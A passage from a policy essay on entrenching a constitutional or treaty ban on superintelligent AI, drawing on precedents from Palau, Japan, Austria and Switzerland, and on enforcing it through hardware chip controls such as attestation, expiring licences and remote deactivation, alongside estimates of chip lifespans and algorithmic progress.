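| February 1986 | The Compact | 72% |
| December 1986 | The Compact | 65% |
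| June 1987 | The Compact | 67% |
| August 1987 | Amendment to remove the 75% rule | About 71% |
| November 1993 | The Compact, needing only a simple majority | 68% |

Of the failed votes listed, the 1986 one came closest to passing. The president declared the Compact approved, but judges ruled that 72.19% was not enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Not Enough Voters Approved Pact With U.S., Palau Tribunal Rules*. Before the December vote, Slocum writes, a minister told civil servants that he expected them to campaign for the Compact and that anyone who opposed it would be reported to him. Another minister later assured them they could vote as they liked.

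Efforts then shifted from approving the Compact to changing the rule that nuclear materials needed 75% of the vote. Constitute's *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)* shows that a constitutional amendment needs only a majority of votes nationally and majorities in three-quarters of the states. The Los Angeles Times' *Palau Shifts Nuclear Stand* (1987) reported the first successful vote for such a change, which President Lazarus Salii presented as a matter of economic survival. Palau's courts struck down that amendment in 1988, which restored the 75% rule. Voters passed another amendment in 1992, and it survived. A year later they approved the Compact with less than the 75% that the old rule required.

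In *Wong v Nakamura* (1994), the Supreme Court of Palau dismissed a final attempt to stop the Compact. It noted that the 1993 vote was the eighth on the subject in ten years, and that the share in favour had been between 50% and 75% every time. Opponents had argued that so many votes amounted to coercion, but they produced no evidence that anyone had voted under duress.

Palau's rule blocked the Compact with the United States for about a decade, and it still applies to other countries because the 1992 amendment exempts only the Compact. But the Compact's supporters could try again after each of their seven losses, so its opponents had to win every vote. Supporters of an AI ban would face the same problem. The ban's drafters could close the gap in Palau's text by requiring the same supermajority to change the rule as to lift the ban. They could also limit how often the question can be put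 to a vote.

### Japan: a new meaning for the same words

The Japanese people renounce war in Article 9 of their 1947 constitution and declare that they will never maintain land, sea or air forces. Yet Japan has had the Self-Defense Forces since 1954. Successive governments argued that the article permits the minimum force needed to defend the country, and for decades they also held that this limit ruled out fighting to defend an ally.

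Prime Minister Shinzo Abe wanted to change that. In 2013 he proposed lowering the two-thirds requirement for amendments, much as Palau had changed its rule, but the idea was unpopular and he dropped it. On 1 July 2014 his cabinet instead reinterpreted Article 9, without a referendum or any change to the text, to allow Japan to help defend a close partner if an attack on that partner threatens Japan's own survival. Parliament passed matching laws in 2015.

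For decades, Japanese governments cited Japan's Article 9 to keep the armed forces small and away from foreign wars. But the article also shows how far a provision's meaning can shift when courts don't intervene. Japan's Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional. Palau's judges did rule when their government attempted a similar reinterpretation. In *Gibbons v. Salii* (1986), they had to decide whether a ship passing through with nuclear weapons on board was "using" or "storing" them. In the records of the constitutional convention, they found a cable in which the American ambassador had warned that the draft might keep US warships out. The delegates had refused to change the draft, so the judges concluded that the ban covered ships in transit.

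The drafters of a constitutional AI ban would need to put detailed examples of what it prohibits in the official record. If the ban covered AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a government could build a system that was far better than people at almost everything and argue that it was legal because it was mediocre at one task. A court could use the examples to judge that argument, provided it was willing to hear the case.

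### Austria and Switzerland: bans that have held

Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf and never switched it on. In a referendum on 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected opening it, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Parliament then banned nuclear power by ordinary law. Some politicians kept trying to open the plant until the Chernobyl accident in 1986 ended their hopes.

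The constitutional ban came only with the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999), the constitutional law for a nuclear-free Austria. It forbids nuclear weapons on Austrian territory, and it forbids building fission power plants or starting up any that already exist. The drafting committee was unanimous, and it explained in its report, the Nationalrat's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), that the law needed a two-thirds majority so that only an equally broad majority could abandon the policy.

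The Austrian ban has lasted, but it is hard to say how much the constitution contributed. The ordinary statute had already held for two decades, including the years when public opinion was most divided, and hardly anyone in parliament opposed the ban by the time Austria entrenched it. Entrenchment will matter more if opinion turns. An undated petition, *Energieangebot erweitern* ("widen the energy supply"), asks for changes that would let developers build and run research prototypes of new nuclear technologies in Austria. Pressure on an AI ban would probably also begin with calls for a research exemption, because it sounds harmless and would preserve expertise.

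Switzerland's constitution bans cloning humans and altering the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos. Voters first approved the article containing this ban in the early 1990s, and the country kept the ban when it replaced the whole constitution (Swiss Confederation, 1999). On 14 June 2015, voters relaxed another rule in the same article to make it practical to test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them, but they left the ban on cloning and heritable genetic changes as it was.

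On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters added a five-year moratorium on genetically modified crops to the constitution as a temporary provision. Parliament has extended it repeatedly by ordinary legislation since 2010, so it is still in force two decades later, although any parliamentary majority could have let it lapse. Swiss farmers and shoppers mostly don't want the crops and lose little by doing without them. An AI ban could not rely on either condition. One advantage of renewing a ban every few years is that politicians have to restate why it exists.

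### Should the dead bind the living?

Thomas Jefferson made the classic objection to entrenchment in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs to the living, and that one generation has no more right to bind the next than one country has to bind another. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and every law should expire after that. Elkins and his co-authors later found that the median lifespan of constitutions is, by coincidence, also nineteen years.

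Jefferson anticipated the objection that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. He answered that factions and bribery get in the way, so a power of repeal is not as good as automatic expiry. A supermajority rule strengthens his point, because it lets a minority keep a law that most people have come to reject, as a minority in Palau did for ten years.

Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead also leave improvements behind, and that the living can fairly inherit some of the obligations that go with them. He worried that laws with an expiry date would never earn much respect, and that each approaching deadline would set off a struggle.

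Later defenders of entrenchment add the idea of precommitment, which means restricting one's future choices to protect a long-term interest from a short-term temptation. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A legislature might likewise expect a recession, or a rumour about a foreign project, to tempt its successors to gamble on superintelligence. Palau's drafters reasoned similarly when they described the environment as a trust for all citizens, "living and yet unborn", but they still let three-quarters of the voters overrule them.

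The analogy is imperfect because Ulysses bound only himself, for an afternoon, while an entrenched ban binds other people for decades. Much of the argument still holds, because some mistakes are worse than others. If superintelligence would kill everyone, building it would leave later generations with no choices, while a mistaken ban would deprive them of its benefits only until they lifted it. This reasoning assumes that they can lift it, so it supports making a ban hard to repeal but counts against making one that can never be amended.

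Fairness also depends on how the ban came about. Austria adopted its ban by a two-thirds majority and required the same majority to undo it, so later politicians faced the same threshold as those who had passed it. Likewise, 78% of Palauan voters approved the constitution that set the 75% threshold. It would be much less fair for a bare majority to bind its successors with a two-thirds rule.

### One country's constitution

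A constitution binds only the state that adopts it. Austria's drafters accounted for this by requiring parliament to ensure that victims of a nuclear accident can claim compensation, where possible from those responsible abroad. Compensation makes sense for an accident at a foreign reactor, but it would be little use if a superintelligence built in another country caused human extinction, as some people fear.

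A constitutional ban would also be much weaker in China than in the United States. China's National People's Congress can amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote. In 2018 it removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, and no Chinese court could have overturned the result. The Chinese leadership could therefore undo a ban at a single session of the Congress, whereas undoing an American amendment would take years unless opinion shifted as sharply as it did before Prohibition was repealed in 1933.

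American drafters could respond by making their ban apply only while China complied with a treaty. Palau's 1992 amendment has a similar condition, lasting only as long as the Compact conflicts with the constitution. But American politicians who wanted to end the ban would then have a reason to accuse China of cheating. An unconditional ban would avoid that problem, but few senators would vote for an amendment that kept the United States from responding to a Chinese project. Either way, a government would have to know what was happening inside the other country's data centres.

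## How could chips enforce the ban?

A chip control is a mechanism in a chip or its firmware (the basic software stored on the chip) that reports, limits or disables the chip's use. Treaties and constitutions work only as long as officials obey them, so supporters of chip controls want data centres to stop working even if their host government decides to break the ban.

### Why start with hardware

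Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. Anyone can copy code or model weights in minutes, but very few companies can make AI chips, which requires a factory that costs billions of dollars. According to Scher and colleagues, as of 2025 Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC fabricated around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which serve as the main processors. Most AI chips came from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants could run. ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and two or three companies dominated high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside the processor.

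A control built into Nvidia's next design would reach most of the world's new AI computing power. Owners replace AI chips every few years, so chips with controls would gradually displace those without them. The MIRI draft would have inspectors follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and would halt production at any plant they could not monitor. The Executive Council could also cap yearly production to stop states from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty.

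Two groups of chips would escape a control that Nvidia introduced. The first is chips from China's own growing supply chain, where Chinese designers would have to add the same control. The second is chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues insist on finding these because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They think intelligence services can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

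Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that American authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have already reached Chinese buyers through intermediaries. At 2025 prices, each billion dollars would buy about 32,000 H100s.

### What each control proves or prevents

Much of the current thinking dates from 2024, when the Center for a New American Security published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, and RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp and colleagues. Both reports dealt largely with export controls, but the same mechanisms could help enforce a ban.

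The simplest control is a secure identity. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip and records a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A correct signature proves that a particular genuine chip answered. The MIRI draft requires states to register the chips in every large cluster and to update the register at least every 90 days. It asks for serial numbers where they exist, but a secret key would be much harder to fake than a printed number.

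With attestation, the chip also calculates and signs a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the inspector compares it with the fingerprint of an approved version. This proves which program is present, but not that the customer is using it for something permitted, so the approved software would also need to record what the chip does. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors rerun some declared jobs to check that the declarations are accurate.

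In a location check, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area. Location checks are useful against smuggling, but they don't show what the chip is computing.

Limiting the speed of the links between chips would restrict what the chips can compute. In large-scale training, thousands of chips work on one model and must repeatedly combine their changes to its weights. Once a model is trained, a small group of chips can answer a request without exchanging much data with other groups. Scher and colleagues write that, with 2025 algorithms, training needs much higher bandwidth than running a model, so chips on slow links could run models but not train large ones. The RAND report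 discusses a version called a fixed set, in which chips communicate at high speed only within a small group chosen in advance.

The size of the limit matters. The MIRI draft counts separate machines as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second. At that speed, sending one full set of changes to a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about a minute. A training step that normally takes seconds would take over a minute, so the limit would severely slow training but not prevent it. Milder limits have already failed to prevent large training runs. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, to comply with American export rules, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

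An operating licence is a small digital file that names the chip, the permitted uses and an expiry date. The licensing body signs the file with a secret key. The chip checks the signature and runs until the licence expires, then accepts no more work until it receives a new licence.

Remote deactivation lets an authorised body shut a chip off at any time, temporarily or for good. The main difference from a licence is that the chip keeps running unless it receives a shut-off command, whereas a licensed chip stops unless it receives a new licence.

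A ban's limits have to tighten as algorithms improve, so a control that does one fixed job would suit it badly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls that governments could update after the chips were installed, though anyone who can tighten the limits this way can also loosen them. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. The design pairs the AI chip with a "guarantee processor" that checks whether each job follows the current rules, and encloses both in a secure casing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also discusses fitting such controls to existing chips, and forming clusters over encrypted links so that a chip can exchange data only with approved partners.

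### Who can switch the chips off

The MIRI draft includes remote deactivation among the methods its technical body may adopt. The Executive Council could use it to disable chips if inspectors could not verify compliance. But because the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each veto disabling their own chips, so the power would be useful mainly against other countries.

The draft has a stricter rule for clusters whose use nobody can verify. Their owners must power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, but a determined government could still ignore this legal duty.

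Mutual shut-off switches, which Scher and colleagues left out of the draft, would be stronger. Drafters could also require several states to approve each operating licence, or put the clusters in third countries. These arrangements differ mainly in what happens when governments disagree.

| Arrangement | What stops the chips | If the US and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivation by the Council | A joint decision | The chips keep running |
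| Mutual shut-off switches | A command from either power | Either can shut off the other's chips |
| Licence that both powers must sign | Expiry, unless both renew | The chips stop |
| Licence that three of five states must sign | Expiry, unless three renew | The other three states decide |
| Clusters in a third country | The host cuts the power | The host decides |

With mutual switches, a government that discovered a secret training run could respond quickly without bombing the data centre. The switches would also be dangerous in a crisis. Each side would know that the other could destroy much of its computing industry in minutes, and might act first for fear of losing the chance. A false alarm could do permanent damage. A switch that shut chips down for a month would be less frightening, but also a weaker deterrent.

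Siting clusters abroad would add a physical barrier to the cryptographic ones. If American and Chinese companies ran their largest clusters in, say, Switzerland, a government that left the ban would have to seize them from another country before it could use them freely. Ordinary customers would notice little, since many already rent computing power from distant data centres, but armies and intelligence agencies would object strongly. American policy is also moving against placing chips abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 17 November the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries, because Chinese companies were using data centres there to train models.

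### One licence through a year

Suppose an American data centre has 100,000 H100-equivalents and a licence to run existing models. Each licence lasts three months and needs signatures from the United States and China. In December, inspectors from both countries check the chips against the register and find nothing wrong. Both governments sign, and the chips start work on 1 January. The governments renew the licence on 1 April and 1 July.

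In September, the Chinese inspectors cannot account for 400 chips, and China declines to sign the next licence. The data centre's chips keep running through September and stop accepting work on 1 October. China has done this without winning a vote, persuading an American court or threatening anyone. The operator eventually finds the missing chips at a repair depot, the inspectors confirm their identities, and China signs on 20 October. The data centre restarts after losing nearly three weeks of business. It would have stayed off if the operator had never found the chips.

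The same dispute would have ended differently under the Council's deactivation power, because the United States could have vetoed any order to disable the chips. With expiring licences, a cluster stops unless somebody approves it, rather than running until somebody stops it. The people who wanted to keep a large cluster running would have to win every renewal, just as supporters of Palau's nuclear rule had to win every vote to keep it.

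Licences would also help if a state withdrew from the ban. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state could keep its clusters running for much of the twelve-month notice period. If licences lasted three months and the other power stopped signing them, the clusters would shut down within that time, whether or not the departing government cooperated.

A three-month licence could still give a large data centre enough time to far exceed the draft's limit for a training run. At full rated speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, almost 800 times the limit. Even a one-week licence would allow about 60 times the limit. Licences would therefore have to be combined with a control on what the chips do, such as slow links. Drafters could also have licences expire after a set number of operations, but running popular models also takes many operations, so a limit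 low enough to prevent training might shut down legitimate services.

States could use the power to withhold a signature for blackmail. China might refuse to renew an American licence to win a trade concession, and the United States could then refuse to renew a Chinese one. The risk of a lapse grows with the number of signatures required. If each state had a 2% chance of refusing in any quarter, independently of the others, a licence that needed two signatures would lapse at least once in about 15% of years, and one that needed five would lapse in about 33%. Requiring any three of the five would cut the risk to about 0.03% a year, though the true figure would be higher because allies would often refuse together. But neither the United States nor China would readily accept a system in which three other states could license its rival's clusters over its objection.

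Refusing to renew a licence would also hurt innocent users, since the same chips might serve hospitals, schools and thousands of businesses. The official who let the licence lapse would get the blame, and after twenty uneventful renewals would be tempted to sign without looking closely. The governments could reduce the pressure to renew by licensing each building separately, so that a dispute over one cluster would not close a whole company.

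### What exists in late 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the most prominent tracking system in use. Customers install the software in their data centres, and it estimates where chips are from chip data and network delays. It also checks the chips' integrity, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), which reported in May that Nvidia was offering the software for free. The system covers parts of identity, attestation and location. It does not let Nvidia turn chips off, which is the feature that would matter most for enforcing a ban. Nvidia has said that the software contains no "kill switch", according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

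In early November 2026 the system was still voluntary for most customers, although Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join to get official partner status. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the number of chips covered was over 100,000, a small fraction of the millions it has sold, and promised to keep checking customers' sites in person.

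The announcement came as Congress was preparing to make tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act was introduced in the House in May 2025, and FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

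In early December, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. This may have removed the last serious obstacle to the Act, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, though it had not yet passed this one. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard explains that chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

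The part of the bill most relevant to a ban is a study of further measures, including protection against tampering and verification of what chips are computing. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate's original bill would give the Commerce and Defense departments a year to assess these measures. The Commerce Department could then require them within two years. If Congress keeps that timetable and passes the bill this month, the requirement could take effect at the end of 2029.

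Even then, the law would serve a different purpose from a ban, because it would keep American chips away from China without restricting what American companies do at home. A treaty would need controls in each country's data centres that the other country's inspectors could trust. Trust is already low. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. A control designed to help one country watch another would probably have to be redesigned, with both countries examining every part, before either would rely on it.

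### Why inspectors would still have to be there

Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that existing technology probably had security flaws that would let a chip's owner avoid remote monitoring. Their draft therefore begins with inspectors at the data centres, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Clusters that inspectors could not watch would have to stay off until better controls were ready.

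Scher and colleagues take their estimate of how long that might be from the 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security. The report estimated that workable but less secure controls could be ready in months, but that controls able to withstand secret cheating by a capable state, which would face serious consequences if caught, would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by late 2025, so they counted the full two to five years from then. Manufacturers would next have to get the controls into data centres. Scher and colleagues think adapting existing chips could take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were, while the 2024 report allowed about four years for new chips. Together, the two stages would end between late 2028 and late 2032 for adapted chips, and between late 2031 and late 2034 for new ones, assuming serious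 work had started in late 2025.

Fleet Intelligence does little to shorten that wait. It helps honest customers show auditors where their chips are, but a ban would have to deal with governments that want to hide what their chips are doing.

The delay matters most at military and intelligence sites. The MIRI draft allows fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring at these sites, because no government wants rivals near its most secret computers. But automated monitoring does not yet work well enough. Until it does, governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to those sites, switch the chips off, or accept weak checks in the places where a secret project would be easiest to hide.

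## Would chip controls survive decades of hardware change?

Chip controls that could withstand cheating by a capable state may not reach most data centres before the early 2030s. If governments wanted a ban to last until 2060, the controls would then have to work for nearly thirty years, about twice as long as researchers have been training leading AI models on graphics chips.

Over decades, chips without controls would wear out, which would help the ban. But training methods would improve, so the remaining chips could do more. Other hardware would compete with the controlled chips, and the controls would become less secure as attackers studied them. These changes would happen at different speeds.

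### How long uncontrolled chips last

Companies have already bought millions of AI chips with no control that could enforce a ban. Inspectors could find most of them in large data centres, but any that their owners hid would remain a danger until they failed.

Many published figures on chip life are little help because they come from a dispute about company profits. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry expects big technology companies to understate the depreciation of their chips by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Investors care about a chip's economic life, which ends when electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns (Princeton CITP, *AI Chip Lifespans*, 2025). One estimate in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) puts economic life at three to five years and physical life at five to ten. The research institute Epoch AI found that recent chip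 designs stayed in use for the largest training runs for a median of 3.9 years after release. A government running a secret project would ignore the economics and keep paying to run old chips if it could not buy new ones.

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip most AI developers use) a much shorter physical life, at most three years under heavy load. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces that claim to an anonymous Google employee whom an interview company had probably paid. He also notes that Google says it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load, and that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

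The best long record of GPU failures comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, and 4,220 of them (about 22%) had at least one serious failure. That is a little under 4% a year if every GPU served the whole period. Cooling made a large difference. Goedecke reports that among the best-cooled racks, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years, while six-year survival ranged from just over 60% to over 90%, depending on the GPU's position.

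Modern AI chips draw more power than older ones and may fail more often. Space Daily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined two and a half years of errors on a system that included A100s and H100s, and projected that large operators would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with failures. But the 2025 study counted errors rather than permanent chip losses, and Meta's figure may include repairable faults.

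If an uncontrolled stock of chips shrank by 10% a year, an illustrative rate, it would halve in about 6.6 years. A state that hid 10,000 chips in many small sites when the ban began would have about 3,500 working chips after ten years and 1,200 after twenty. At 4% a year, the stock would take 17 years to halve, and 4,400 chips would still work after twenty. The state could slow the losses with better cooling, or by keeping some chips switched off as spares.

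Meanwhile, the legal stock of chips might be growing, and a government that left the ban could seize those on its territory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival countries whose total computing power keeps doubling every six months. One country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it resumed two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months to close the same capability gap, because it would have far more chips. These numbers come from a hypothetical scenario, but they are a good reason to use the cap on chip production that the MIRI draft allows.

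### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

Wear removes perhaps a tenth of the hidden chips each year. Algorithmic progress has been much faster, though researchers disagree about how fast.

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They took a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learns from, and adjusted it so that the same size and amount of text counted for more each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their result that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest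 because it covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and ends before developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

In December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published a higher figure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

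C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

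Because k is part of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no progress to a 50-fold fall each year, depending on which Llama family they used.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the same month, uses a simpler method. For each of a series of capability levels, it finds the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, then estimates the rate of progress from the slope of a line through those models. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall in required compute each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. The post's final estimate, which allows for other evidence, is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

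The two estimates from December 2025 differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up, meaning how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, makes catch-up faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while MIRI included them because developers will keep using the technique.

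Some of MIRI's higher figure may not reflect real progress. Critics commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and that reasoning models use extra compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, one critic who thought the method unreliable forecast a roughly 13-fold fall on MIRI's measure over the following year.

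The slower rate at the frontier is arguably the right one to use for a ban on superintelligence, because nobody has built a superintelligence that a secret project could distil. Catch-up matters more for containing lesser systems. If a company trained a dangerous model shortly before the ban, small groups might be able to reproduce it within a few years.

The ban might slow algorithmic progress by freezing the size of training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that newer methods reduce the computing needed by a much larger factor in larger runs. Over a decade, the reduction might be only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ operations, but according to Epoch AI it exceeds 20,000-fold at 10²³. On this view, much of the measured progress came from applying a few inventions to ever larger runs, so it should slow if runs stop growing. The evidence is thin, because the experiments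 stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the results for larger runs are extrapolated. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and developers could keep improving it without larger runs. The best guess in Epoch AI's post is that progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

### What happens to the 16-chip limit

The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Suppose that limit is exactly right when the ban begins. If the compute needed for a given capability then falls by a factor of r each year, one H100 will do the work of the original 16 after ln 16 / ln r years.

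| Yearly fall in required compute | Source of the rate | Years until one H100 matches 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Assumes a research ban that works | 29 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 4 |
| 3-fold | The 2024 estimate, rounded | 2.5 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | 1.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.2 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's overall view | 0.9 |

The safe limit today may be well above 16 chips, which would give the ban years of margin, so the table does not mean that one H100 could produce a superintelligence in 2029. But any margin would shrink at these rates. At threefold a year, regulators would have to lower the limit to five chips after one year and to a single chip in the third year. After that they would be regulating powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think that nobody should.

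Progress might also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention with the same effect would reduce a safe limit of 16 chips to about two, perhaps before the technical body knew about it.

The research ban therefore largely determines how long a chip limit lasts. To slow progress from threefold a year to 1.1-fold, the ban would have to eliminate more than nine-tenths of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it succeeded, and hidden chips failed at 10% a year, the two effects would almost cancel out, so the hidden stock would become no more dangerous over time. If progress continued at threefold a year, 10,000 hidden chips would dwindle to 5,900 after five years, but those 5,900 could do as much work as 1.4 million could at the start.

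*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### Hardware outside the controls

The MIRI draft accounts for new chip designs by setting its limits in operations per second. A future chip would count towards the limits if its owner could configure it for AI.

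Falling hardware prices are a greater difficulty. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computing power that a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year. At that rate, the price of a cluster equal to 16 H100s would fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to around $36,000 after ten years and $2,600 after twenty. The draft's limits on research into more efficient AI chips should slow the fall, but chips for games and phones would presumably keep improving. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because so few individuals own that much hardware, but after twenty years the same limit might apply to hobbyists.

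Faster home internet could cause a similar problem. Scher and colleagues chose the draft's threshold for linked machines, 25 gigabits per second, because it is faster than connections outside data centres. If ordinary connections became that fast, regulators would have to raise the threshold or treat the computers in neighbouring homes as a data centre.

Developers might still be able to train a model across many small, legal clusters, even with slow links between them. Barnett suggests several responses if such methods improve. Regulators could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to train large models on them, or lower the limit on cluster size. Internet providers could look for the traffic that training produces, though a skilled operator might disguise it, and intelligence agencies could search for the people involved.

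A rival chip industry would take much longer to appear. Barnett notes that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature, and he considers it easier to track new chips than to find those already sold. The slow pace of development offers more reassurance for a ten-year ban than for a forty-year one. The ban would also give countries that could not buy chips without controls more reason to make their own.

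Controls on large clusters also depend on nobody having already trained a dangerous model. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. If someone stole or released such a model, governments would need to control small groups of chips immediately, even if algorithms were improving slowly.

### Keys, cryptography and firmware

A chip control also needs maintenance to stay secure. With operating licences, for example, a thief who copied the signing key could license any chip. If the licensing body lost the key, every chip would stop when its current licence expired. The body would need spare keys, secure places to keep them, and a way to make chips accept a new key in place of an old one. It would have to keep all of this working through reorganisations, budget cuts and the retirement of the people who designed the system.

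Cryptography also becomes easier to break over time. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and banks and companies relied on it for years, but by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find one of its keys in under three days. Designers can now choose much stronger methods, but a large quantum computer, if anyone built one, could forge the types of signature that most devices check today. Standards bodies have published replacements, but a chip could switch to them only if its makers had planned for that, because engineers often fix the first step of a chip's security permanently in the silicon.

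Firmware that nobody can update keeps its flaws permanently, but an attacker who takes over a central update system can disable the controls everywhere. Scher and colleagues point out that owners might also decline to install updates. An expiring licence would help, since the licensing body could refuse to renew it for any chip with old firmware.

The stock of uncontrolled chips shrinks as they wear out, but a serious flaw in the controls could undo years of that decline. If a million chips shared a design and someone published a way around its control, all of them would become uncontrolled at once. They would still be in declared buildings, though, where inspectors could switch them off. Barnett therefore classes the defeat of chip monitoring as reversible, the spread of untracked hardware as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

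Each new generation of chips can correct the faults of the last, but a ban would slow the replacement of old chips. If governments capped chip production and slowed the development of better chips, owners would have less reason to replace their old ones, and old controls would stay in use longer.

### What happened to earlier controls

In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials with legal authority obtain the keys. It had largely abandoned the chip within about three years. A researcher found a way around part of the design, but the larger problem was that hardly anyone wanted the chip. Customers could buy encryption without a government key, including from abroad, and no law required them to choose Clipper.

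Film studios and electronics companies did better at getting copy protection into people's homes, because every licensed DVD player had to include it. But programmers published a way to defeat the DVD system about three years after the first players went on sale. Owners had no interest in protecting the system, and they could take their players apart in private. Once one person found a method, everyone else could download it. Manufacturers could not easily fix players they had already sold. With later systems, companies could cancel compromised keys and update players, which limited the damage from each attack but did not stop the attacks.

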